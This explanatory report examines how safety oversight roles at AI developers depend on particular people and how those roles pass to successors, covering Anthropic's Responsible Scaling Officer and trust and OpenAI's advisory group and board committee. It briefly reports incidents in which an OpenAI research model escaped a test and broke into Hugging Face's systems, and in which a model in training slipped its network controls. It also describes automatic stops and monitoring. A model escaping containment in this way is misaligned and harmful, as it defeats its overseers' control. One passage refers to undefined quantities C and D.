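# Key-person dependence and succession in AI developers' safety oversight roles

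## Safety oversight roles at AI developers and what it means to depend on a person

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies under which particular officers and committees assess a model's dangers and decide whether the company can keep training it or release it. The people in those positions change, sometimes without anyone outside the company noticing. In April 2025 a reporter learned from LinkedIn that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela was no longer OpenAI's head of preparedness, in charge of its work on catastrophic risks. Candela had left the post about three weeks earlier, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

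### Why a safety framework needs someone to decide

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks from its models and decides whether to train, use or release them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. They say the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

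OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers only very large harms. To count as a "severe harm", an event must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2025 text is the second version, and OpenAI was preparing another in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI (2026) has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, which matches its practices to legal requirements and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

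OpenAI's written procedure for handling dangerous capabilities looks almost mechanical. The company picks a capability, such as hacking, and describes two levels of it. A model at the "High" level could, for example, automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. At "Critical" it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems with no human help. Before a release, staff run automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance and put the results in a report. OpenAI requires safeguards before release if a model reaches High, and during development as well if it reaches Critical.

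Oversight roles are needed because test scores alone don't settle whether a model is dangerous. A score is an indirect measure of a capability that no one can observe directly, and OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools and techniques may later get more out of the same model. OpenAI says the finding that a model has crossed a threshold therefore also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Somebody has to decide whether a borderline score means danger or a flawed test, and whether to spend more time finding out.

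Anthropic is in much the same position. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company concedes that it cannot specify in much detail ahead of time which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks instead for a strong argument that the risk is contained, and admits that two parties may disagree widely about what a good argument looks like. Other industries call such arguments safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats them as a goal, because each new level of capability brings surprises that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

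OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 illustrates the judgment involved. The company first announced that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. After more tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that "we now believe" it does. Someone had to decide when to move from "might" to "we now believe" and how to treat the model in the meantime.

These calls also cost money, which is one reason it matters who makes them. The person weighing an ambiguous test result works for the company that would have to pay. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has argued its earlier policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a crossing would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

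### Who holds a role, and what the role allows

An oversight role is a post or body that a safety framework charges with reviewing, approving or blocking such decisions. The holder is whoever occupies it at a given time. Some roles belong to a single officer, like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the staff member responsible for carrying out the RSP. Others belong to an advisory group of employees, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which dates back to the first version of the company's framework (OpenAI, 2023). There is usually a deciding executive, who at OpenAI is the chief executive or their designee. A board-level body, such as the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, sits above management.

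A role's strength depends on its decision right, meaning the stated power that comes with the role, and is hard to judge from the kind of role alone. Five decision rights are worth distinguishing, and a vacancy affects each differently.

| Decision right | What the holder can do | If the post is empty and no rule covers the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Hold a decision up until they agree to it | The decision waits |
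| Block | Stop a decision that would otherwise go ahead | The decision goes ahead |
| Recommend | Put a formal opinion to whoever decides | The decider acts without the opinion |
| Be consulted | Give a view when the decider asks | The decider has nobody to ask |
| Be informed | Learn what the decider chose | The notice reaches nobody |

When a role whose approval is required for a launch is vacant, launches are held up and the company will notice within days, whereas a vacancy in a role with the right to block launches causes no visible change. People often conflate the two powers because either can stop a launch.

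One body can hold several of these rights, depending on the decision. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is an independent trust that elects most of the company's directors. Normally the chief executive and the RSO approve Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports, and the trust and the board are informed afterwards. If the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks, both the trust and the board must approve the report. When Anthropic changes the policy itself, the board approves the change and the trust is only consulted. Saying that the trust "oversees safety" would be accurate in all three cases, but it would not tell the reader whether the trust approves a decision, is consulted on it or is informed afterwards.

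OpenAI's SAG can recommend but not block, because the company's leadership can overrule it. This arrangement is disputed, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges the company to remove leadership's power to overrule the SAG.

### What leaves with the holder

Key-person dependence is the degree to which a safeguard works only while a particular person is in place. A role-based safeguard assigns powers, duties and information to a post, whoever holds it, while a person-dependent safeguard relies on one individual's standing, knowledge or will. Most real arrangements combine the two, but a framework's text shows only the role-based part.

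Formal power should be the easiest to keep when a role changes hands, because a memo can transfer it. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and its chief technology officer, as Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). Power is harder to transfer when it was never written down, or when the rules give it to a named person and don't provide for a successor.

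Knowledge takes longer to hand over. David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years there. He had written the safety reports behind 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). A successor can still read the reports and the framework but may not be able to find out the reasons behind them, such as why a threshold was set where it is or which test the drafters did not fully trust. Good internal records would explain much of this, but one former employee's account suggests that OpenAI's were hard to use. The employee told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

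Standing is the weight that colleagues give to a role holder's word. It determines whether engineers bring a problem early and whether an executive will delay a launch because of one worried conversation. Aleksander Mądry, an MIT professor, was head of preparedness at OpenAI until the company moved him to other work in July 2024. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous recollection, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, though, other people at OpenAI held safety titles at the time without much influence, and Mądry's successor might not inherit his influence along with the title.

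Oversight also depends on an officer's willingness to object, which no handover can supply. That willingness depends partly on temperament and partly on what happened to the last person who objected, or who colleagues think objected. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the company's oversight bodies. They argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that abrupt dismissals under unclear rules had left their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI's explanation, quoted by 爱范儿, is that the three had mishandled sensitive information in breach of company policy. They dispute this and have an obvious stake in the matter, so the letter is weak evidence about why OpenAI fired them. It is somewhat better evidence of how an officer can lose power while staying in the post. Officers rely on researchers to report problems, and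 even an officer who is willing to object cannot object to problems that go unreported.

Robinson himself made this sort of complaint when he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. A job description can specify a required signature more easily than it can specify a culture.

### If the holder left tomorrow

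A rough test for key-person dependence is to imagine that the person in the role resigns tonight, then ask who would make the decisions, what information they would have, and who outside the company would know. Two invented roles illustrate the test.

Suppose an AI developer requires a release officer's signature for every major launch. Its framework names a deputy who takes over immediately if the officer resigns or falls ill. If the deputy is away too, launches wait. The officer keeps a file of every open question, with the test results and the arguments on each side, and the deputy sits in on the reviews. The company must tell its board about a change of officer the same day and announce it publicly within a week. Now suppose the officer quits two days before a launch. In the file, the deputy finds a note that the biology results looked suspiciously low and that the officer had asked for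 a second run. The deputy may still make a bad decision, but knows about the officer's doubt and can stop the launch. Outsiders will learn within a week that the post has changed hands.

Another developer has a well-liked senior safety adviser. The only relevant line in its framework is that leadership "consults internal experts as appropriate", but engineers habitually show her each new model, and in three years she has talked the executives out of two launches. She has not written down the history of these decisions. She also quits on a Tuesday, with the same worry about the same biology results. The launch goes ahead on Thursday without breaking any rule, because no rule required anyone to ask her.

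The adviser fails the test, but for three years she may well have been the better safeguard of the two. The test measures what remains after someone leaves rather than how well the role works day to day, so a company could pass it with a mediocre officer and an equally mediocre deputy.

A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had consolidated governance under the SAG, so there was an answer to who would take charge after Candela's exit, but no good answer to who outside the company would know.

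The test also detects missing powers, missing records and silence towards the public, but it reveals very little about a person's standing or willingness to object. The deputy in the first example might have the authority to sign, the file and the public notice, and still sign everything submitted.

### Whether the safeguard survives or only the title

People who follow these companies disagree about whether a role-based safeguard keeps working after the person in the role leaves or continues in name only.

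There is a good case for writing oversight powers into a role, because a safeguard that depends on one admired person is fragile. Turnover can also be part of the design. Members of OpenAI's SAG serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the stated aim is to keep continuity while bringing in fresh perspectives. A new holder may also question an assumption that their predecessor had stopped noticing.

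The sceptical view is that a safety title guarantees little. Safety leaders have left OpenAI so often that Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* compares the work to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company was still advertising for a head of preparedness in December 2025, at a base salary of $550,000. The title had therefore outlasted several holders, but the advertisement does not show whether the next one will be listened to.

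Events at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 fit either view. The Financial Times reported that the company had split up its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denies disbanding it, and told TNW that the research leaders for each risk area report to its head of safety. Early in August the company slowed work on its next model because of the model's hacking abilities. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) points out that something inside the company still stopped a model, however its teams were organised. A safeguard that does not depend on a particular team or its leader would ideally have this result. But OpenAI has not disclosed who made the decision, so outsiders cannot tell whether it came from a role working as intended or from one senior person who happened to be worried.

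An oversight role that works as a safeguard is usually hard to distinguish from one that exists only in title. Many launches raise no serious objection, and for those launches both kinds of role produce the same paperwork. The difference shows only when the evidence is ambiguous, the launch is valuable and the person in the role is new.

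## What authority the frameworks give to officers and advisory groups

Anthropic and OpenAI differ mainly in whose agreement a launch needs, since experts at both companies look at much the same kind of evidence. If a trained model has one borderline test result a month before its launch date, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has to approve the launch. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group gives an opinion, but the chief executive can overrule the group or go ahead without waiting for its opinion.

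### A launch under Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 of the RSP took effect on July 8, 2026. It was the fifth version in under five months, so its details may soon change.

Anthropic's process centers on Risk Reports, which it issues every three to six months and which cover all its publicly deployed models. Staff experts draft each report, colleagues check it for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) receive the report and comments, judge whether the risk assessment is adequate, and decide on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) then receive the report, the decision and the internal feedback.

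Anthropic gives no rule for resolving a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO, so on a plain reading either one can hold up a report by refusing to approve it.

Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, though. Suppose the borderline model is ready two months after the last report. If it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must publish an analysis of the new one. But the approval procedure applies to Risk Reports, and the policy has no equivalent for these shorter analyses. At that point the main safeguard is the RSO's own duty to approve deployments, which is one of six that Anthropic lists:

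1. Propose updates to the policy as needed.
2. Approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments.
3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy.
4. Oversee how the company implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources.
5. Receive and address reports that the company may have broken the policy.
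6. Make judgement calls about what the policy means and how it applies.

Approving deployments is the strongest of these powers. The RSO also reviews contracts, but Anthropic does not state that the RSO can refuse one. It does not state who controls the budget when the RSO thinks safety work needs more money.

The power to interpret the policy is probably significant, because whoever holds it has some control over which questions reach the board. Anthropic (2026) describes a case from 2024 in which it replaced some tasks that the policy had specified for a test of autonomy. The wording was ambiguous, and on one reading the company should have updated the policy as well. Under the current rules, the board must approve any update, but the RSO alone can decide what the existing text means.

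### When the board and the trust must agree

The exception is a Risk Report that relies heavily on the risks posed by other developers, an argument Anthropic calls "marginal risk". The board and the LTBT must also approve such a report. Requiring more than the two executives' approval makes sense because almost any developer in a race can make this argument, and executives who want to launch have a motive to find it persuasive.

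The condition that triggers this rule is weaker than the rule itself, because someone has to decide that marginal risk played a "major role" in the case, and Anthropic does not give that decision to the board or the trust. Presumably it falls to the RSO as a question of interpretation. If so, the RSO decides whether approval from the RSO and one other person is enough.

A report that cited competitors as justification without the extra approvals would still have many informed readers, because the board and the trust receive every report and at least 200 employees read the unredacted version. This limits the apparent loophole, but those readers would see the report only after the decision had been made.

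In April 2026 Anthropic gave the LTBT more say over outside scrutiny. The trust can now request an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, and the company needs its approval to choose the reviewers. The trust also gets regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. A full external review is compulsory if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version is so heavily redacted that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. Any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board and the trust can make that finding about the redactions.

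In an ordinary case these powers do not let the trust stop a launch. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the RSO have already approved it. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external review before the board and the trust do theirs, but it does not yet require this. (The trust's power to elect directors is a separate and slower kind of influence.)

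### Complaints, including complaints about the officer

The RSO receives reports that Anthropic has broken its policy, which creates a conflict of interest if the RSO is the person at fault. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, provided an anonymous channel to the RSO and a route to the board for complaints about the RSO's conduct. The current policy lets staff report anonymously or under their own names and gives them a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. When a report concerns the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member.

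Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and to protect the people who make them. It updates the board every quarter on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public. A separate noncompliance policy, posted in March 2026, lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help, since people who are unsure whether a rule applies often keep quiet.

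The RSP does not specify who investigates a complaint about the RSO after a director receives it. It also has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, whose approval counts as much as the RSO's.

### How Anthropic's powers have moved

The board had a more direct role under version 1.0, in 2023, when Anthropic expected it to approve evaluations in advance. The company dropped this in version 2.0, in October 2024, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical. It also expanded the RSO's duties. The RSO had originally been closer to a compliance officer, reporting to the board and the trust each quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy and where it had fallen short.

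Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the RSO had to share a decision to deploy with the board and the trust before acting on it. Under version 3.4, they share their decision promptly after approving a Risk Report. This change in timing may matter more than it seems to. Neither version gives the board a veto at this step, but a director who hears about a launch beforehand can still raise concerns.

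Employees have lost some access too. Until July 2026, Anthropic's rule was to share fully unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. The rule now is to share them with "at least 200" employees, and everyone else with regular clearance gets a minimally redacted version. Anthropic says it made the change because some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

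Routine decisions have therefore moved towards two executives, while the trust has gained a vote on marginal-risk cases and approval over the choice of outside reviewers. Whether this reduces oversight depends a good deal on how often Anthropic needs the marginal-risk argument, which may be often if its competitors stay close behind.

### Which framework OpenAI is following

It is hard to establish which rules govern a launch at OpenAI. On August 18, 2026, the company announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had concluded that the document, most of which dates to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, links its concern to early evidence about Astra and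 to an OpenAI model having broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework appears to remain in force, with newer practices on top of it. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the existing framework on September 1, and on September 28 it was still "working on a framework" to codify its safety practices for training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, explains how the company protects against dangerous models from training to release, but it is not a new edition of the Preparedness Framework.

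In that text OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. Astra appears to have reached Critical before that update. The statement was not a promise, but OpenAI was left handling its most dangerous model so far under rules it had already called out of date.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate legal document that addresses Californian and European law, does not settle the matter. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But it relies on the Preparedness Framework for its chain of command, referring readers to Appendix B of that document for more detail on how the company decides about deployments. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary, and OpenAI is rewriting it.

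### A launch under OpenAI's framework

OpenAI does not specify which staff write its Capabilities Report, which covers its pre-launch tests. The company could therefore reorganise its preparedness team in the summer of 2026 without amending the framework, but nobody in particular has to answer for the report.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities. It can find that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which means slower and more expensive evidence such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff prepare a Safeguards Report on how harm could come about, how well the planned protections work and what risk remains. The SAG then recommends deployment, asks for more testing of the protections, or finds them inadequate and proposes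 something better. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", even though its job may require disrupting a launch.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises leadership, which decides how much of the remaining risk to accept. Leadership can decide without the SAG taking part, since OpenAI specifies that the group has no ability to "filibuster". This clause sensibly prevents the group from blocking a launch by never reaching a view, but it also means that a slow or depleted SAG does not delay decisions. The Future of Life Institute proposes a ban on overruling the SAG, which would achieve little if leadership could still decide before the group had reported.

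The SAG does make the final decision on some questions, including whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. Any employee can propose publishing a safety incident, and if colleagues disagree, the SAG decides whether to publish it, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's November document.

The power to decide which models OpenAI's framework covers is potentially large, because models outside it don't go through any of its process. It is unclear who ultimately holds this power. One part of the framework gives leadership "all final decisions", while another gives the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) the final determination on coverage, and OpenAI doesn't explain which would prevail.

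The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that a model can cause harm before any launch decision. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it escaped during an internal cybersecurity test. The framework requires reports to the SAG before a deployment. OpenAI can choose to review a model during development if it forecasts a severe risk then, but this depends on the forecast being right. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A stronger SAG would have made little difference if nobody saw a reason to refer the model to it.

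OpenAI's newer procedure partly addresses this. According to 日本時事新聞, the company now separates research, internal use and public release, and a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Internal use gets its own review because employees' copies of a model can access the internet, Slack and the company's source code. The reviews are compulsory, but the SAG "may" examine the decisions made at each stage and is not required to.

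### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the committee can see how the process works, review decisions and demand reports from leadership. The framework gives the full board the power to reverse a decision or order a different course.

In October 2025, OpenAI reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that recognise the authority of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to require additional safeguards, up to halting a release. This is more authority than the Preparedness Framework alone indicates. But it is a power to block, so it helps only if the committee's members learn about a problem in time.

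### Who can change the rules

An approval power is weaker if the person who wants the launch can change the rules first. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO can propose changes to the RSP, but the board must approve them. OpenAI handles changes to the Preparedness Framework the same way it handles launches. The SAG makes a recommendation and leadership decides, although the board can intervene.

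OpenAI spreads responsibility more widely for its legal framework. The SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership may all propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. Material changes go to the SSC and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary "for oversight", but OpenAI does not state that either body must approve them.

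The two companies also respond differently to risks from competitors' models. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the other developer. In the equivalent case, Anthropic brings in more approvers.

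OpenAI's approach has some merit because a public acknowledgement gives outsiders a chance to object. But the OpenAI leaders who decide on the launch also make the final judgement on whether the conditions hold. Anthropic's approach depends less on two executives' good faith, provided they admit that they are making the argument.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Other developers mostly leave the decision to senior management. The table compares the 2025 versions of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*. The companies may have reassigned some of these roles since California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

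| Developer | Who handles the evidence | Who decides on a launch | How the framework identifies the decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from several disciplines as needed | A leadership team, which can approve the release or ask for more tests or safeguards | Only as leadership |
| Microsoft | Staff, who submit their assessment with a recommendation | The executive officers responsible for the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates | As a group of posts, without exact titles |
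| Amazon | An evaluation team, which reports threshold crossings to the senior vice president for the model's development team, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Senior leadership | Only as leadership, though specific posts receive the reports |
| xAI | "Risk owners" whom the company intends to appoint for areas such as cyberattacks and loss of control | No specified approver | Not at all |

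None of these frameworks names an individual, and neither do Anthropic's or OpenAI's. Microsoft's comes closest to requiring sign-off from the holders of particular posts, and it allows delegates to cover their absence. At Amazon, one of the three people who receive the warning runs the team that built the model. xAI makes its risk owners responsible for reducing risks but doesn't state that they can stop anything.

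Assigning a decision to "leadership" helps continuity because the role never falls vacant, but outsiders cannot tell when the one executive who took the job seriously has left.

### Stopping a model without asking anyone

OpenAI has also partly automated the decision to stop a research job. If its monitoring detects that a research model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job, 日本時事新聞 reports. People can also order a halt through a central control system, which cuts off a job's model output within 35 seconds. The stop is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each researcher remembering to add an off switch.

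An incident on September 20, 2026 shows the value of an automatic stop. A model in training found a gap in its network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. An automatic stop should be faster, and it does not depend on the seniority or nerve of whoever is on duty.

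Automated detection works only for a narrow class of problems. Software can detect that a model has connected to the internet, but nobody has an equally reliable way to tell whether a borderline result on a biology test indicates danger or a badly designed test.

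## Who appoints the holders and who can remove them

Anthropic's chief executive cannot approve a Risk Report unless the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) agrees. But if the chief executive can also dismiss the RSO, they could replace an officer who refuses. The same problem affects any veto held by someone who works for the person it is supposed to restrain.

### Why removal matters as much as formal power

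Suppose an officer refuses to sign off on a launch. A chief executive who cared only about money would dismiss the officer whenever dismissal cost less than the delay, counting legal fees, bad publicity and any colleagues who resign in protest. The veto would then fail, however firmly the approval power is worded in the framework.

The comparison helps show where a veto is likely to fail, even though real executives care about more than money and many would hesitate to fire someone for doing their job. D is largest for the most valuable models, which tend to be the most capable and so the most dangerous. The veto can also weaken without a dismissal, because an officer who can estimate C and D may object only when they expect to win. Outsiders will just see a run of approvals.

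Someone has to be able to remove an officer who is incompetent or who objects to everything, so complete job security would not be a good solution. The main concern is whether the person under review holds that power. In some regulated industries, the law restricts such dismissals. In California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, an employer can by default dismiss an employee without giving a reason, although a contract can change this.

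California's SB 53 protects AI developers' employees who work on severe risks from retaliation for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority over them. The law would probably help an officer fired for writing to the board. It is less clear whether it would help an officer removed for withholding a signature, because it protects disclosures and a refusal to sign may not count as one.

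Reputation and public attention also protect safety officers. If a company fired a well-known officer a week before a major launch, journalists would cover it and some colleagues might quit. The damage to the company would be especially great if it advertises its caution. The damage would probably also increase with the importance of the launch, which partly answers the worry that a company has more reason to remove an officer when a valuable model is at stake.

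But this protection depends on people noticing a departure, and Joaquin Quiñonero Candela's exit from OpenAI's preparedness post went unreported for weeks. The protection also belongs to the individual, so a little-known successor starts without it.

Reputation can even protect the person whom the overseers are trying to remove. OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The episode is good evidence that a popular person can overcome a formal power of removal. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns, so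 the episode did not test a safety veto.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer's own position

In the governance section of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer and calls the holder "a designated member of staff". It does not state there who designates the officer, how long the appointment lasts or who can end it. Since the officer is an employee, management presumably decides, which would ultimately mean the chief executive. Anthropic may have an unpublished rule that gives the board a say, but outsiders can't rely on it.

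The RSP protects the officer's post more than the person who holds it. Anthropic could abolish the post only by amending the RSP with the board's approval, but it can replace the officer without an amendment. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check that somebody held the post and approved the relevant decisions, but a company that had replaced a stubborn officer with a compliant one would still pass.

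Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches. It also says it will not impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. A dismissed RSO could therefore explain what had happened, presumably without revealing confidential details. That possibility gives the company a reason not to dismiss the officer, but neither promise prevents dismissal.

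Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, whom Anthropic has named as RSOs, have had further protection because they are co-founders. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) lists both among the initial members of the company that holds the founders' special voting share. A chief executive would find it awkward to dismiss a co-founder who helps choose some of the directors. A hired successor would have the same approval power under the RSP but not this protection.

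### Who controls the people above the RSO

An RSO who fell out with the chief executive would need support from the board, which supervises management. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, it changed how shareholders elect the board. It now has five classes of shares, and the split among them determines who can replace the directors.

| Share class | Main holders | Voting power |
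|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

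According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus, the trust elects four of the seven directors and the general vote elects the other three. Filling one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the founders agree among themselves, they can fill the three general-vote seats without anyone else's support.

This arrangement shields the board from commercial pressure unusually well. Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google about 13.4%, but neither can vote out a director who delays a product it wants to sell. Some suppliers have contractual rights over Anthropic's financing, which could give them another kind of influence, though Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to apply pressure. Directors who support an expensive delay also have some legal protection because Anthropic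 is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic explains that this form lets directors weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary filing for its listing, states that the trust can generally remove the directors it elects. Four trust-elected directors could outvote the other three and replace the chief executive. Popular AI reports that the filing gives the trustees themselves no authority over strategy or day-to-day management.

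This chain might work too slowly to stop a launch. If the chief executive dismissed the RSO on a Monday for refusing to approve a model, the RSO could write to a director that evening, and a majority of the board could order the company to hold the launch. If the trust-elected directors did nothing, the trustees could replace them, and the new directors could then act. That would probably take weeks, while a newly appointed RSO could approve the model on Tuesday.

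The trustees would also have to find out that the RSO has changed. Their regular briefings might not cover it, since the governance section of the RSP does not require anyone to tell them.

An RSO in this position might do best to approach the board's safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trust elected both men, though it infers this by elimination in Liddell's case. Because they don't owe their seats to the founders, they should find it easier to take the officer's side. Before the listing, however, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so a tied board vote was a real possibility, and ties normally went to the chief executive.

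### Who chooses the trustees, and who can overrule them

Zinner reports that existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, and that each serves a one-year term that can be renewed without limit. Anthropic's chief executive therefore cannot fill the trust with allies. The trustees must give advance notice of appointments to the board's nominating and governance committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. She can sit on the committee because Nasdaq does not require companies under this kind of control to have a fully independent one. The notice gives her an early chance to comment, but not a veto.

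The trust had four members and one empty seat when Anthropic filed for the listing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, identifies them as:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
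- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The distinction would matter if they had to judge whether an ousted RSO had been right about a model. It would matter less if they only had to recognise a suspicious dismissal, because experience of running institutions may be better preparation for that.

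Because the trustees choose their own successors, much also depends on the first trustees, whom the founders helped choose. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". So although the trust is a permanent body with written powers, its value as a safeguard depends partly on who the trustees are.

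It is less clear who can overrule the trustees. In June 2026, before the listing, Fortune (2026) described an academic paper on a "kill switch" that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could apparently use against the trust. In October, loops found no such mechanism in the company's charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to give staff shares that would break ties on some corporate issues. When OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back in 2023, they could only protest and threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff have formal votes on certain matters. If Mowshowitz is right, a popular group of founders could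 use those votes to defeat the trust. The votes could also protect the trust, because the founders would need the employees' support, and employees might instead back the officer who raised the alarm.

### What passes to the trust as founders leave

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote whether seven founders remain or only three. A majority of the remaining founders decides how to cast it, so if three are left, two can decide. If there is no majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

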